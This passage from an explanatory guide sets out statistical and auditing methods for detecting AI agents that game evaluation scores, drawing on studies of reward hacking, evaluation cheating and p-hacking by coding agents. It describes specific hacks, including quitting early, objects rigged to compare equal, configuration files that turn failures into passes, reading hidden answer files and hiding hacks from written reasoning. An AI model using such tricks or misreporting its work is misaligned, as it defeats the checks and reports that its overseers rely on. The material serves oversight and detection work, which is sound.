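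Honest work also scores lower the second time, because the items just above a high cutoff include more lucky scores than unlucky ones. Suppose true quality averages 70 with a standard deviation of 9, and the scoring noise has a standard deviation of 4.3, as it did for the AI essay judges described earlier. If both follow a bell curve, an item that first scored $s$ has an expected second score of

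$$70+\frac{9^2}{9^2+4.3^2}\,(s-70)\;\approx\;70+0.81\,(s-70).$$

Items honestly scored 80 therefore average about 78 on rescoring, and roughly 63% of them would now fail. An operator who treated every failure as gaming would accuse many honest agents.

A better test compares items on either side of the cutoff. In this example, if agents aren't gaming the score, items that first scored 80 or 81 should average about 1.6 points more on rescoring than items that first scored 78 or 79. If many of the items above the cutoff got there through retries, the gap shrinks or reverses, because work with a true quality of 74 will average 74 on rescoring, whatever score it passed with. With 200 items in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, small enough to distinguish a gap of 1.6 from no gap.

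Agents can also mistake noise for progress in their own tests. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of AI agents doing open-ended research. In one task, the agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the results they read as improvements beat the best result so far, partly because rerunning an unchanged setup moved the result by more than most of the changes they were testing. 60% of their follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real. In a chip-design task, 29% of the claimed improvements were real, about the same rate as for experiments on which the agents had stated no verdict. Before approving work based on an agent's own measurements, an operator should repeat the winning measurement.

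### Running a second evaluator

A trick that works on one evaluator may fail on another that checks the work differently. The second evaluator must not share the flaw the agent exploits, and its scores should not have been used to train, tune or select the agent.

The ordinary evaluator in Hu and colleagues' experiments used a testing tool that let a submission interfere with its own marking. Their strict evaluator didn't use that tool. It ran the main solution in a separate process, called the required function on the same test inputs, and compared each answer with the expected one as plain text. A submission that quit early failed because it returned no answer. An object rigged to count as equal to everything didn't help, because the evaluator compared only text. The evaluator also never loaded the configuration file that turned failures into passes.

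Hu and colleagues used the strict evaluator only for auditing, never as a reward. In one set of training runs, where the model's instructions described the tricks, the pass rate under the ordinary evaluator rose while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Anyone following only the ordinary pass rate would have thought the model was learning to program.

If a team begins choosing agents by their results on a second evaluator, it will start to favor agents that happen to game that evaluator. The second evaluator will then no longer be independent, and the team will need a third one.

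Two evaluators can also disagree when no agent has gamed the score. When Shi and colleagues scored the same records twice with one judge model, the median change was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a different judge model, it was 0.08. A drop of several points out of 100 under a new evaluator is therefore weak evidence that any single item was gamed. The evidence is stronger if approved items just above the cutoff drop much more than similar work whose agents had nothing to gain from a higher score.

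### Confirming that an item was gamed

Hu and colleagues' test for a confirmed hack requires a known trick in the code, a pass from the ordinary evaluator and a failure under the strict one, because each of these can mislead by itself. The trick may never run, it may run without affecting the result, or the solution may be correct anyway. Honest work also passes the ordinary evaluator. A submission may fail the strict evaluator for an unrelated reason, such as a difference in how the two evaluators load the program. Together, the pass and the failure show that the submission succeeds only under the ordinary evaluator, but not why, and the known trick supplies a likely reason.

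The definition is deliberately narrow. It covers only three tricks, so a submission that used a new one wouldn't count as gaming. It also misses programs that store the expected answers, because both evaluators use the same test inputs. Some of the Qwen models that Hu and colleagues trained passed the strict evaluator mainly in this way. Extra tests with different input values, hidden from the agent, could catch these programs.

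The same reasoning works outside programming. If a reviewer suspects that a confident summary raised a repair's score from 74 to 81, they can delete the summary and score the repair again several times. If the average returns to about 74 and the fault is still there, the reviewer has evidence that the summary raised the score without the repair fixing the fault.

### Auditing a random sample

Second evaluators also have flaws, so at some point a person has to check the work carefully. The operator should randomly choose the items for this person to check after the agents have submitted them, so that no agent can prepare for an audit.

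Suppose a share $p$ of approved items is bad. The chance that $n$ random audits find none of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly $-3$. A hundred clean audits therefore still allow a rate of 3%, or 180 bad items among 6,000 approvals. The rule also applies to checks on a detector. Hu and colleagues inspected 400 of their confirmed hacks by hand and agreed with every label, so the share of false labels among hacks of those kinds is probably below 0.75%. They report no similar check of the submissions they had left unlabelled, so this says nothing about how many hacks they missed.

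The same formula gives the number of audits needed to catch a problem of a given size. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad item when 1% are bad, an operator needs 299 audits. Real rates can be lower. Hamin and Edelman searched past test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, and estimated how often a model had succeeded by cheating:

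| Type of cheating | Share of all records (at least) | Random audits for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Crashing a server instead of exploiting the set vulnerability | 4.8% | 61 |
| Looking up answers to security puzzles online | 0.3% | 998 |
| Disabling checks in software tests | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| Looking up later versions of the code being repaired | 0.1% | 2,995 |

These shares are calculated from all attempts, including failed ones, so an operator who audits only approved work would need fewer audits. A few spot checks would still miss most of these problems.

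Measuring a rate takes more than finding one case. To estimate a rate near 20% to within 5 percentage points, the operator needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.2\times 0.8}{0.05^2}\approx 246$$

audits, or 250 in round numbers. In the earlier example of inflated confidence reports, agents reported exactly 0.90 for about 4,470 outputs whose real chance of being correct averaged 0.79. An audit of 250 of them would put the error rate at roughly 21%, give or take 5 points, which is clearly more than the 10% that honest reports of 0.90 would imply.

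These figures apply to the system as a whole. An operator who wants the same assurance about each of 50 agents needs the same number of audits for each agent.

### Sampling more heavily just above the cutoff

When agents use gaming to lift near misses over the threshold, the bad approvals cluster at a few scores, and most items in a simple random sample will have other scores. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from CAISI, Britain's AISI and several other organisations, advises evaluators who are exploring records to include cases that barely passed or failed, and to oversample rare but important categories. It also suggests looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, and at agents that solve hard tasks while failing easy ones. The guide adds that such exploration can't establish how common a problem is. To estimate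 that, the operator needs to know each item's chance of selection.

Suppose a system has approved 4,000 items, of which 960 scored from 80 to 83 and 3,040 scored higher. The operator audits 200 at random from each group and finds 50 bad items in the lower group and 10 in the higher one. Pooling them gives 60 out of 400, or 15%, which is much too high because the lower group makes up half the sample but only 24% of the approvals. The operator should weight each group's rate by its share of the approvals:

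$$\hat p=\frac{960}{4000}\times 25\%+\frac{3040}{4000}\times 5\%=9.8\%.$$

Each audited item in the lower group represents 4.8 approvals, and each one in the higher group represents 15.2. The 95% margin of error is about 2.7 points, slightly narrower than the 2.9 points from a plain random sample of 400. The main gain is near the cutoff, where a plain sample would include only about 96 items and the margin on the 25% estimate would be nearly 9 points instead of 6.

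Every approved item needs some chance of being audited. Agents that exploit a flaw in the evaluator often score far above the cutoff, and if the operator never audits work with such high scores, the estimate of gaming among approved items will miss them. Agents that learn which scores are audited may also start trying to score above that range.

Finding one gamed item is a good reason to check the agent's other work. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with the answers in a hidden file. Once a model had read the file in one game, it almost always read it again. But items a reviewer checks because of an earlier finding should stay out of the estimated rate of gaming, since the operator didn't choose them at random.

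### Hiding the pass result from reviewers

A reviewer who knows that an item passed may trust it too much. Hu and colleagues tested this with AI reviewers. A planner that had learned to game the ordinary evaluator wrote instructions for other coding agents, and a separate model reviewed each submission. The reviewer's prompt described it as a senior engineer deciding whether a teammate's solution was correct and legitimate. The reviewer saw the problem and the submission, and in one of the two versions it also saw a line stating that the automated test suite had passed.

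When that line was included, most of the reviewers accepted more confirmed hacks. The line was true, but it only repeated the ordinary evaluator's pass, which the reviewers were supposed to check. Human reviewers may react the same way, though the experiment didn't include any. An operator can avoid the risk by leaving the score and the approval decision off the audit form and mixing in some rejected work, so that reviewers can't assume everything passed.

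Although the reviewers saw the pass result, every one of them reduced the number of hacks that got through when a rejection sent the work back for revision, and several cut it to zero or nearly zero. Catching hacks this way can also stop them from spreading to other agents. But even the strictest reviewers rejected some genuine solutions, so an operator has to measure both missed hacks and false rejections. Asking the coding agents to check their own work before submitting it also reduced hacking in every model tested, but most still produced some hacks.

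### Reading the record of how the work was made

The finished work doesn't always show how the agent got it to pass. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, the agent knew the first six characters of the correct answer. It put a made-up constant into its calculation to produce a result that began with those six characters, and the answer passed.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They called a pass "unearned" if the work didn't show the ability the task was meant to test. They called an unearned pass a "violation" only if the record showed a specific way of cheating, a deliberate choice to use it, and a link to the grade. In one unearned pass that wasn't a violation, an agent wrote all seven required tests but put them in the wrong file, and the evaluator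 missed this.

The broader category matters more for an approval system, because an unearned pass lets unverified work through whether or not the agent meant to cheat.

Luo and colleagues used a program to search each record for signs such as access to a project's version history, contact with outside websites, or use of grading files. A judge model then read the record and those signs and gave a verdict. A second model argued against the verdict, and a third settled any disagreement. This changed the outcome in 7.9% of cases.

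The violation rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, is the share of tasks in which at least one passing attempt was a violation. It covers only tasks that all the models in the comparison passed. The rate was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for Claude Fable 5, but fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra, on 96 tasks. Most violations involved finding the official repair in the version history. The models didn't all have the same access to that history or to the internet, so the falls may partly reflect different test conditions.

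To check the method, two of the authors labelled 39 runs themselves. They agreed on whether a pass was legitimate in 34 cases, or 87%. But Cohen's kappa was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the runs fell into one category, so chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement. One author was also consistently harsher than the other. The two authors agreed on the full three-way label in 31 cases, and the judges matched them in all 31. By the rule of three, zero errors in 31 cases is still consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%, and these were probably the easier cases.

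### How often judge models are right

A judge model can read every record, but it will miss some gaming and flag some honest work. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models as judges on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. Each example contained a task and an AI system's response, sometimes with a long record of the tools it used. The judges estimated the probability that the response involved reward hacking. Testing one judge on the whole set cost less than five dollars.

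The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen hack a higher probability of being a hack than a randomly chosen clean example. Guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. When a probability of 50% or more counted as a flag, the judges wrongly flagged between 2.2% (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and 35.3% (GPT-5 Nano) of clean examples.

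About half of the examples were hacks, probably a far higher share than an operator would see. With so many hacks, even a mediocre judge is usually right when it flags something. The following table applies the judges' error rates to 10,000 outputs, of which only 100 are hacks. Quan and colleagues don't state the share of hacks that each judge caught at this threshold, but it follows from their other figures.

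| Judge | Hacks caught, out of 100 | Clean outputs flagged, out of 9,900 | Share of flags that are hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 89 | 218 | 29% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 90 | 347 | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86 | 634 | 12% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 85 | 3,495 | 2% |

All four catch a similar number of hacks, but GPT-5 Nano would give reviewers more than ten times as many flags to check as Gemini. Even with Gemini, seven out of ten flags would be false alarms, so a flag is a reason to check an item, not proof of a hack.

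Reviewers also need to sample the outputs that the judge didn't flag. If they checked all 307 of Gemini's flags, they would find 89 hacks. If they then audited 299 of the 9,693 unflagged outputs and found no hacks, up to 1% of the unflagged outputs, or about 97, could still be hacks. In this example, 11 of them would be.

The judges did worse on records of agents using tools, which are the closest to what many operators have. The four strongest judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of such records than on the rest. Gemini's figures imply that it caught only about two-thirds of the hacks in those two datasets.

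The way the labels were made may explain part of this gap. People reviewed the labels for only 936 of the 5,021 examples, all in those two datasets. An AI judge checked 2,146 and a program checked 334. The other 1,605 were unchecked, and their labels came from the instructions telling a model to produce a hack or a clean response. Hacks produced on instruction may be more obvious than hacks an agent finds itself. The datasets also differed in length and subject, so the cause is uncertain, but the results on the human-reviewed records are the safer guide to real use.

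A judge also shouldn't rely on the agent's written reasoning. On a smaller comparison set, Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.645 when it was given only the reasoning, but only to 0.950 when it was given everything except the reasoning. In Hu and colleagues' training runs where the instructions didn't include the tricks, the two Qwen models hid or disguised about 30% of their hacks when writing their reasoning, and the Llama and Gemma models hid or disguised nearly all of theirs.

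### Testing judges on known cases

Shi and colleagues compared their system's results with outside rulings on runs from PostTrainBench, in which agents have ten hours to improve a small language model. The benchmark's auditors had already ruled on 90 of the 91 runs and found cheating in 11. The system flagged 10 of those 11. It missed the other because the script that prepared the training data never appeared in the record, so no judge could have found the cheating there. With only 11 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%.

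The system asks a language model, acting as judge, to quote the record and answer narrow questions about the quotations, three times each. A program discards any quotation that doesn't match the record exactly. This removes invented quotations, though the judge can still misread real ones. A typical run took 652 calls to the judge, so the method is better suited to checking selected items than everything a busy system approves.

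It also flagged 13 other runs. If all of these were false alarms, the false-positive rate would be around 16%. But some of these flags may be right, because the auditors had ruled only on whether an agent had trained on test questions or used a forbidden model, while the system also counted other practices, such as rerunning one method and reporting the luckiest result.

Planted flaws, like those in Roth and colleagues' games, give clearer labels because nobody has to judge what happened. An operator can similarly plant a harmless flaw in a few test tasks, run the judge on the resulting records, and count how many uses of the flaw it misses. This measures how well the judge catches the planted flaw, which may be easier to recognise than one nobody has thought of. The labels can also be too harsh. In Roth and colleagues' games, opening the hidden answer file counts as a hack even if the model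 doesn't use the answer.

Some researchers instead check whether two judges agree. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, a Claude judge and a GPT judge agreed on 95% to 98% of runs, depending on which model had done the task. The verdicts are consistent, but both judges could be making the same mistakes.

Comparison with a person's labels is better evidence. For *hacktrace* (2026), someone outside the research team labelled 305 coding records without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the final labels on 97% of them. Two of the nine disagreements were clear mistakes by the judge, which had flagged programs that always gave the same output even though that output was correct. Five concerned edits to a test file that the annotator didn't count as shortcuts, and two were borderline. Most of the disagreements were therefore about what counts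 as gaming, and an operator can reduce these by writing clearer rules before labelling starts.

### NIST's practice for reviewing records

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the centre set up its own judge models. An operator could follow much the same steps:

1. **Start with judges that flag too much.** CAISI's first versions flagged, for example, any internet search or any successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then checked the flags and narrowed the rules. False alarms are easy to remove at this stage, whereas nobody notices the cases that a cautious judge misses.
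2. **Give the judge the intended solution.** This made the judges much more reliable on security puzzles, where they had been flagging legitimate solutions.
3. **Give examples of what counts and what doesn't.** CAISI wrote separate examples for each set of tasks. Clearer rules in the agents' own instructions also reduced false alarms.
4. **Combine several judge models.** One judge's occasional mistakes then matter less, and cases where the judges disagree show which rules are unclear.
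5. **Make the flags easy to check, and keep the results.** The judge should cite the place in the record that it relies on. The operator can then use the reviewers' verdicts to test later versions of the judge.

CAISI also suggests scoring code with extra tests that the agent can't see. It doesn't report error rates for its judges, so the evidence for these steps is practical experience rather than measurement. Dubois and colleagues recommend some of the same steps in their guide, but CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says that CAISI contributed to that guide, so it isn't independent support.

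CAISI told its judges whether the agent had succeeded, because they had trouble working it out from the record. This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' result, but the two tasks were different. CAISI's judges were looking for cheating, while Hu and colleagues' reviewers were deciding whether to accept the work, and a pass is a better reason to accept work than to rule out cheating. An operator can check whether the pass result makes its own judge more or less accurate by running the judge with and without it on records that people have already labelled.

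## Finding which agents respond to the cutoff

An audit can show that an approved item is bad, but not whether the agent would have done the same work if nothing had depended on the score. To find that out, a reviewer has to compare what the agent did with what it would have done without those stakes. If the agent is a program that the reviewer can reset, the reviewer can run it again under that condition. If the agent is a hospital, an insurer or a model that its vendor has withdrawn, the reviewer has to estimate the answer from how other agents handled similar work.

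### Statistical significance as a cutoff

The most developed replay method comes from statistics, where the cutoff is a p-value of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Results with a p-value at or below 0.05 count as significant, so here a low value is favourable. If there is no real effect, an analyst who chooses one analysis before seeing the data still gets a significant result 5% of the time.

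That figure no longer holds once the results influence the choice of analysis. Suppose an agent has two analyses to choose from, looks at the first one's p-value, $p$, and picks that analysis with probability $1-p$. When there is no effect, the first analysis is significant in 9.75% of the cases where the agent picks it, almost double the intended rate.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice, and set every effect to zero. They then asked AI coding agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result on 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88% and GPT-6-Luna on 98%.

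An agent that reported the best of 18 independent tests would get a significant result about 60% of the time. The three agents above that rate must have searched more widely, for example by restricting the sample or changing the control variables. Opus, Sonnet and Sol reported that they typically ran more than 300 tests.

Each chosen analysis was sound on its own. In a companion simulation, the researchers ran Luna's programs on new data with no effect, and the results were significant only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. A reviewer who checked the code would have found nothing wrong, because the error came from choosing which result to report.

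### Replaying the agent on part of the data

Gunsilius and colleagues detect this kind of choice as follows:

1. Run the agent once on the full data. Save the analysis it chooses, the p-value it reports and the program that computes it.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data, each perhaps a tenth of the full size, and run the saved program on each one. Put the subsamples where the p-value is at least as low as the original in one group and the rest in another.
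3. Reset the agent and give it one of the subsamples, with the original instructions. Do this once for each subsample, up to a set number in each group.
4. Ask each replayed agent to state the model it used and the hypothesis it tested, and then whether these match the original analysis.
5. Compare how often the agent chose the original analysis in the two groups.

If the agent chooses the analysis more often in the group where the result looks good, the result influenced the choice. The difference between the two groups shows how much influence it had, and no difference means it had none. The reviewer doesn't need to know how the agent searches or what else it considered.

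The replays have to look like ordinary work. The researchers drew subsamples without repeating any rows, because agents often react to odd features in the data. In early trials, some agents spent time trying to explain why the sample size in the codebook differed from the one in the data, so the researchers changed those numbers.

### The selection multiplier

Let $q$ be the original analysis and $u$ the p-value it gave. The selection multiplier is

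$$\lambda=\frac{\Pr(\text{agent chooses } q \mid \text{p-value of } q\le u)}{\Pr(\text{agent chooses } q)}.$$

This ratio compares how often the agent chooses the analysis when the result is at least as favourable as the original with how often the agent chooses that analysis overall. A value of 1 means the result made no difference to the choice.

The multiplier $\lambda$ also corrects the p-value. If there is no effect, a fixed analysis gives a p-value of $u$ or less on a share $u$ of datasets. Among the datasets on which the agent chooses that analysis, the share is $u\lambda$ by Bayes' rule. The corrected p-value is therefore the reported one times $\lambda$.

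To estimate it, let $a_1$ be the share of replays that choose $q$ in the favourable group and $a_0$ the share in the other group. With no effect, a dataset belongs in the favourable group with probability $u$, so

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{a_1}{u\,a_1+(1-u)\,a_0}.$$

In one test, Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna survey data on 154,921 people in 46 countries. The instructions came from an imaginary researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, who wanted a policy brief to lead with the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. Luna reported that support for helping the unemployed was lower in countries with more immigrants, with a p-value of 0.0123. In the replays, it chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others, so $a_1=0.158$ and $a_0=0.064$. This gives

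$$\hat\lambda=\frac{0.158}{0.0123\times0.158+0.9877\times0.064}\approx 2.42,$$

and the corrected p-value is about 0.030.

Luna tried to limit its search by restricting itself to six welfare outcomes at the start. After the first regression, it described the others in its log as a "breadth check" that wouldn't affect its choice of model. It then chose the outcome with the clearest negative estimate. An operator who read only the log might have believed that the other outcomes wouldn't affect the choice, but the multiplier is clearly above 1.

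The finding itself survived, because even the upper confidence limit for the corrected p-value was below 0.05.

### How well the correction worked

The correction brought false findings down to roughly the intended 5%. The first row of the table is a simple program that usually picks the smallest of six p-values, and its uncorrected rate follows from that rule. The other rows are for Luna. The third row uses data from three published economics studies, with a treatment that could not have had any effect.

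| Data | Significant as reported | Significant after correction | Significant with an analysis fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, simple program | 22% | 4.2% | 5% |
| No effect, simulated trials | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% |
| No effect, data from real studies | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% |
| Smaller real effect, simulated trials | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Larger real effect, simulated trials | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

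The corrected rates for Luna come from only 99 and 102 datasets. Five false findings in 99 are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. The method also counts a result as not significant when it can't make an estimate. This happened in 19 of the 99 simulated trials without an effect, because no replay chose the original analysis again, so some of the low error rate comes from this rule rather than accurate correction.

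The last two rows show that this protection makes real effects harder to detect. When the programme had the smaller real effect, the corrected test detected it about half the time, while a test fixed in advance would have detected it nearly 80% of the time. An operator who can fix the analysis beforehand should usually do so, and keep replay for cases where the agent's freedom to explore is part of its value.

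### Why the result for one task may not hold for another

The same model can respond to the cutoff on one task and ignore it on another. Gunsilius and colleagues gave several agents data from a 1994 study of fast-food jobs after New Jersey raised its minimum wage, and asked for the most statistically compelling result. Luna's multiplier was 1.72, which raised its p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. Two stronger GPT models had slightly higher multipliers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1, even though it had reported significant results on 74% of the simulated trials with no real effect.

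Sonnet wrote that picking the smallest of about 30 p-values would overstate the evidence. It also mentioned the original study in 18.7% of its logs, so it might have been repeating a known analysis. The researchers disguised the data and tried again, and the multiplier was still close to 1, so recognition is unlikely to explain the result. A clean result on this task is still weak evidence of how Sonnet behaves elsewhere, so an operator has to test an agent on the kind of work it will do.

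The replays also showed which choices the agent adjusted. Luna could choose among several measures of employment and decide whether to control for differences between restaurant chains. It chose each option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result. Luna also had a default measure, which it used 39% of the time even when another would have looked better. Its reported p-values bunched just below 0.05.

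Reviewers who read only the finished analyses would have missed this. One AI reviewer judged 98.5% of them methodologically sound, and the figure rose to 99.5% after a second model checked its verdicts.

Agents' own corrections are a poor substitute for replay. On the New Jersey data, Sol counted 26 tests and applied a standard adjustment for multiple testing, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Replay raised it only to 0.053. Sol's count depended on the path its analysis took, and ranged from 6 to 194 tests in other runs on parts of the same data. In the simulated trials, agents never returned the adjusted p-value as their main finding.

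### Assumptions and cost

The method can correct a p-value only under these conditions:

- **The units in the data are independent.** Whole countries or households can be the units, but the method doesn't yet cover time series or maps.
- **The p-value would be accurate if the analysis had been fixed in advance.** Replay doesn't fix a faulty test.
- **The agent's reports are accurate.** It must describe its analysis truthfully and judge correctly whether two analyses match. This is a lot to ask of an agent under suspicion, so the researchers suggest having a stronger model check the matches.
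- **The agent behaves similarly on smaller datasets.** If results influence its choice more on the full data than on the subsamples, the correction will be too small. More replays won't help.
- **The agent chooses the original analysis reasonably often.** A vague request such as "find something interesting" can lead to so many different analyses that hardly any replay repeats the first one.
- **Nobody changes the instructions after seeing results.** A person who reads the output and asks for another try is also selecting, and the reviewer can't reset a person.

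The reviewer also needs the model, tools and settings used in the original run, but may be unable to get the same model once the vendor updates it.

The replays take the most time. Gunsilius and colleagues used 240 or 640 for each simulated trial, 1,000 for the immigration analysis and 3,000 for the New Jersey data. The agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the saved program took to run. Using a small pilot to decide how to divide the replays between the two groups cut the number needed by a factor of three to five.

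Detecting whether an agent responds to the cutoff takes fewer replays than correcting a p-value precisely. If the true rates were those in the immigration example, 15.8% and 6.4%, about 175 replays in each group would give an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Running that many is practical for a new version of an agent or an important decision, but not for each of 10,000 outputs.

### The agentic bootstrap

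A reviewer can instead keep the data fixed and change the agent's instructions. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) did this in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* to find out how unusual a reported result is among all the results that reasonable analysts might have reached. They call the method the agentic bootstrap.

They gave agents the immigration question with a pro-immigration, anti-immigration or neutral outlook, and ran 20 agents with each. Every agent tried 100 analyses and logged them all. After an AI reviewer had removed those with major errors, 4,392 remained. For a reported result $t_0$, the m-value is

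$$m=2\min\{\Pr(T\le t_0),\ \Pr(T\ge t_0)\},$$

where $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from this collection. An m-value below 0.05 puts a result among the most extreme 5%.

Miao and colleagues then looked at 897 analyses by human research teams that had studied the same question. If the teams' results had been typical of the collection, 5% would have had m-values below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant results. This fits selective reporting, but the human teams may also have used sensible methods that the agents rarely tried.

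The m-value depends on which analyses are in the collection. Adding agents with extreme views would make extreme results look more normal, even if the data and the reported analysis stayed the same. The m-value also measures something different from the selection multiplier. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value of 0.23 for Luna's immigration result, using 811 analyses from their own runs. The result was unremarkable among those analyses, yet Luna was more than twice as likely to choose that analysis when it looked good.

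However, the agentic bootstrap is much cheaper. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so the whole collection cost about $100. These runs can be reused for any number of claims about the same question. At that price per run, the 1,000 replays for a single immigration result would cost about $1,700.

Logging every attempt also showed where the differences came from. Agents with opposing outlooks got nearly the same results in their first round of ten analyses. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and again when each picked one result to report.

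### What changing the instructions can miss

An agent may ignore a suggested opinion and still respond strongly to a cutoff. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with opposing outlooks and got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues had mainly used. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that favoured its assigned outlook. Yet Luna found something significant in 97 of 99 datasets with no effects, so an operator who tested it only with slanted instructions would have approved it.

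Testing agents with blunt requests can also give false reassurance. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on data from four published studies that had found no effect. According to a software page on the Python package index PyPI, both agents refused an explicit request for significant results and called it misconduct. But Miao and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that explicit prompting can get around such refusals and inflate the estimates, while ordinary or slanted wording has only modest effects. The harmless-sounding request for a "compelling, defensible finding" led to false findings at least half the time.

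An instruction may also affect an agent's work in ways that don't appear in the overall numbers. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested an instruction to pick the defensible result that best matched a hypothesis. The agents' estimates barely changed, but Claude Code's written verdict flipped. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), a similar nudge did not lower overall accuracy. But on tasks where the data or code was missing and the right answer was to say so, accuracy fell from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex. An operator should therefore compare conclusions as well as scores, and look separately at tasks where the right answer is to report that the work can't be done.

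### An extension: replaying with a different approval cutoff

The same idea could show whether an agent responds to an approval cutoff, though nobody appears to have tested it in this form. A reviewer can change the cutoff for a single piece of an agent's work, whereas cutoffs for whole institutions change only when a law or policy does.

Suppose an agent's draft repair has scored 78 and the agent can still revise it. The reviewer saves everything at that point and restarts the agent from there many times. The reviewer tells the agent that the cutoff is 80 in half the runs, so the draft fails, and 75 in the rest, so it passes. The draft, the score and the task are identical in every run, so any systematic difference between the two groups in what the agent does next comes from the cutoff.

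With invented numbers, 200 restarts at each cutoff might give these results:

| What the agent does next | Cutoff 80 | Cutoff 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a confident summary and leaves the fault in place | 30% | 5% |
| Repairs the fault | 25% | 10% |
| Submits the draft unchanged or does something else | 45% | 85% |

This agent responds to the cutoff with both honest repairs and gaming. Failing the draft raises the rate of honest repairs by 15 percentage points and the rate of gaming by 25, each with a margin of error of about 7 points. Either response might lift the draft's score over 80, so the reviewer needs to check independently whether the fault is gone.

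A placebo helps here as well. The draft passes whether the cutoff is 70 or 75, so switching between them should have little effect on the agent's behavior. If the behavior changes substantially, the agent may be reacting to the number in its instructions rather than to whether the draft passes.

This test can detect whether an agent responds to the cutoff, but it can't produce a corrected quality score. The correction for p-values works because 5% of them are expected to be at or below 0.05 when there is no effect. A similar correction for quality scores would require knowing in advance what share of honest repairs should score 80 or more, which nobody knows.

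The test can also miss gaming. A model that learned in training to aim for 80 may keep doing so whatever cutoff its instructions give, and an agent that adds a confident summary to everything will do so at both cutoffs. If the two halves don't differ, the agent didn't respond to this change, but it may still be gaming its scores.

### Comparing agents that nobody can rerun

When replay is impossible, the obvious approach is to compare agents' pass rates and audit those with the highest. This can pick out the wrong agents if some of them receive easier work. Suppose two agents handle 1,000 items each:

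| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items passed | 640 of 800 (80%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Hard items passed | 60 of 200 (30%) | 360 of 800 (45%) |
| All items passed | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) |

Agent A has the higher pass rate overall, but Agent B passes more often on both easy and hard items. If each had received an equal number of both, A would have passed 55% and B 67.5%. An auditor looking for unusually high pass rates should start with B.

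*Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of comparison into a method for ranking agents by their willingness to game. Its main example is American health insurance. The government pays private insurers more for patients with more diagnoses, so an insurer can gain by reporting illnesses that patients don't have, which is called upcoding.

In their model, an insurer whose patients have a true diagnosis rate of $d^*$ chooses a reported rate $d$ to maximise

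$$R(d)-\gamma\,c(d-d^*),$$

where $R$ is the payment and $c$ is the cost of exaggerating. The gaming deterrence parameter, $\gamma$, measures how heavily that cost weighs on the insurer. An insurer with a low $\gamma$ is more willing to game. All insurers share the same $R$ and $c$ and differ only in $\gamma$ and in their patients.

If the payment is simply $d$ and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, the best choice is

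$$d=d^*+\frac{1}{2\gamma}.$$

The government sees $d$ but not $d^*$, so it can't work out $\gamma$ exactly. A reported rate of 10% could come from an honest insurer whose patients really are that ill, or from one that made up every diagnosis. In the second case the exaggeration is the whole 10%, which gives the lowest possible $\gamma$, here 5, but the data don't provide an upper limit. A value that the data can only narrow to a range is called partially identifiable.

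An example from Chang and colleagues shows that ranking insurers by this lower limit would be a mistake. In the example, Insurer 1 games more but has healthier patients. The last two rows are calculated from the formula.

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence, $\gamma$ | 10 | 30 |
| True diagnosis rate | 5% | 12% |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lowest $\gamma$ that fits the report | 5 | 3.66 |
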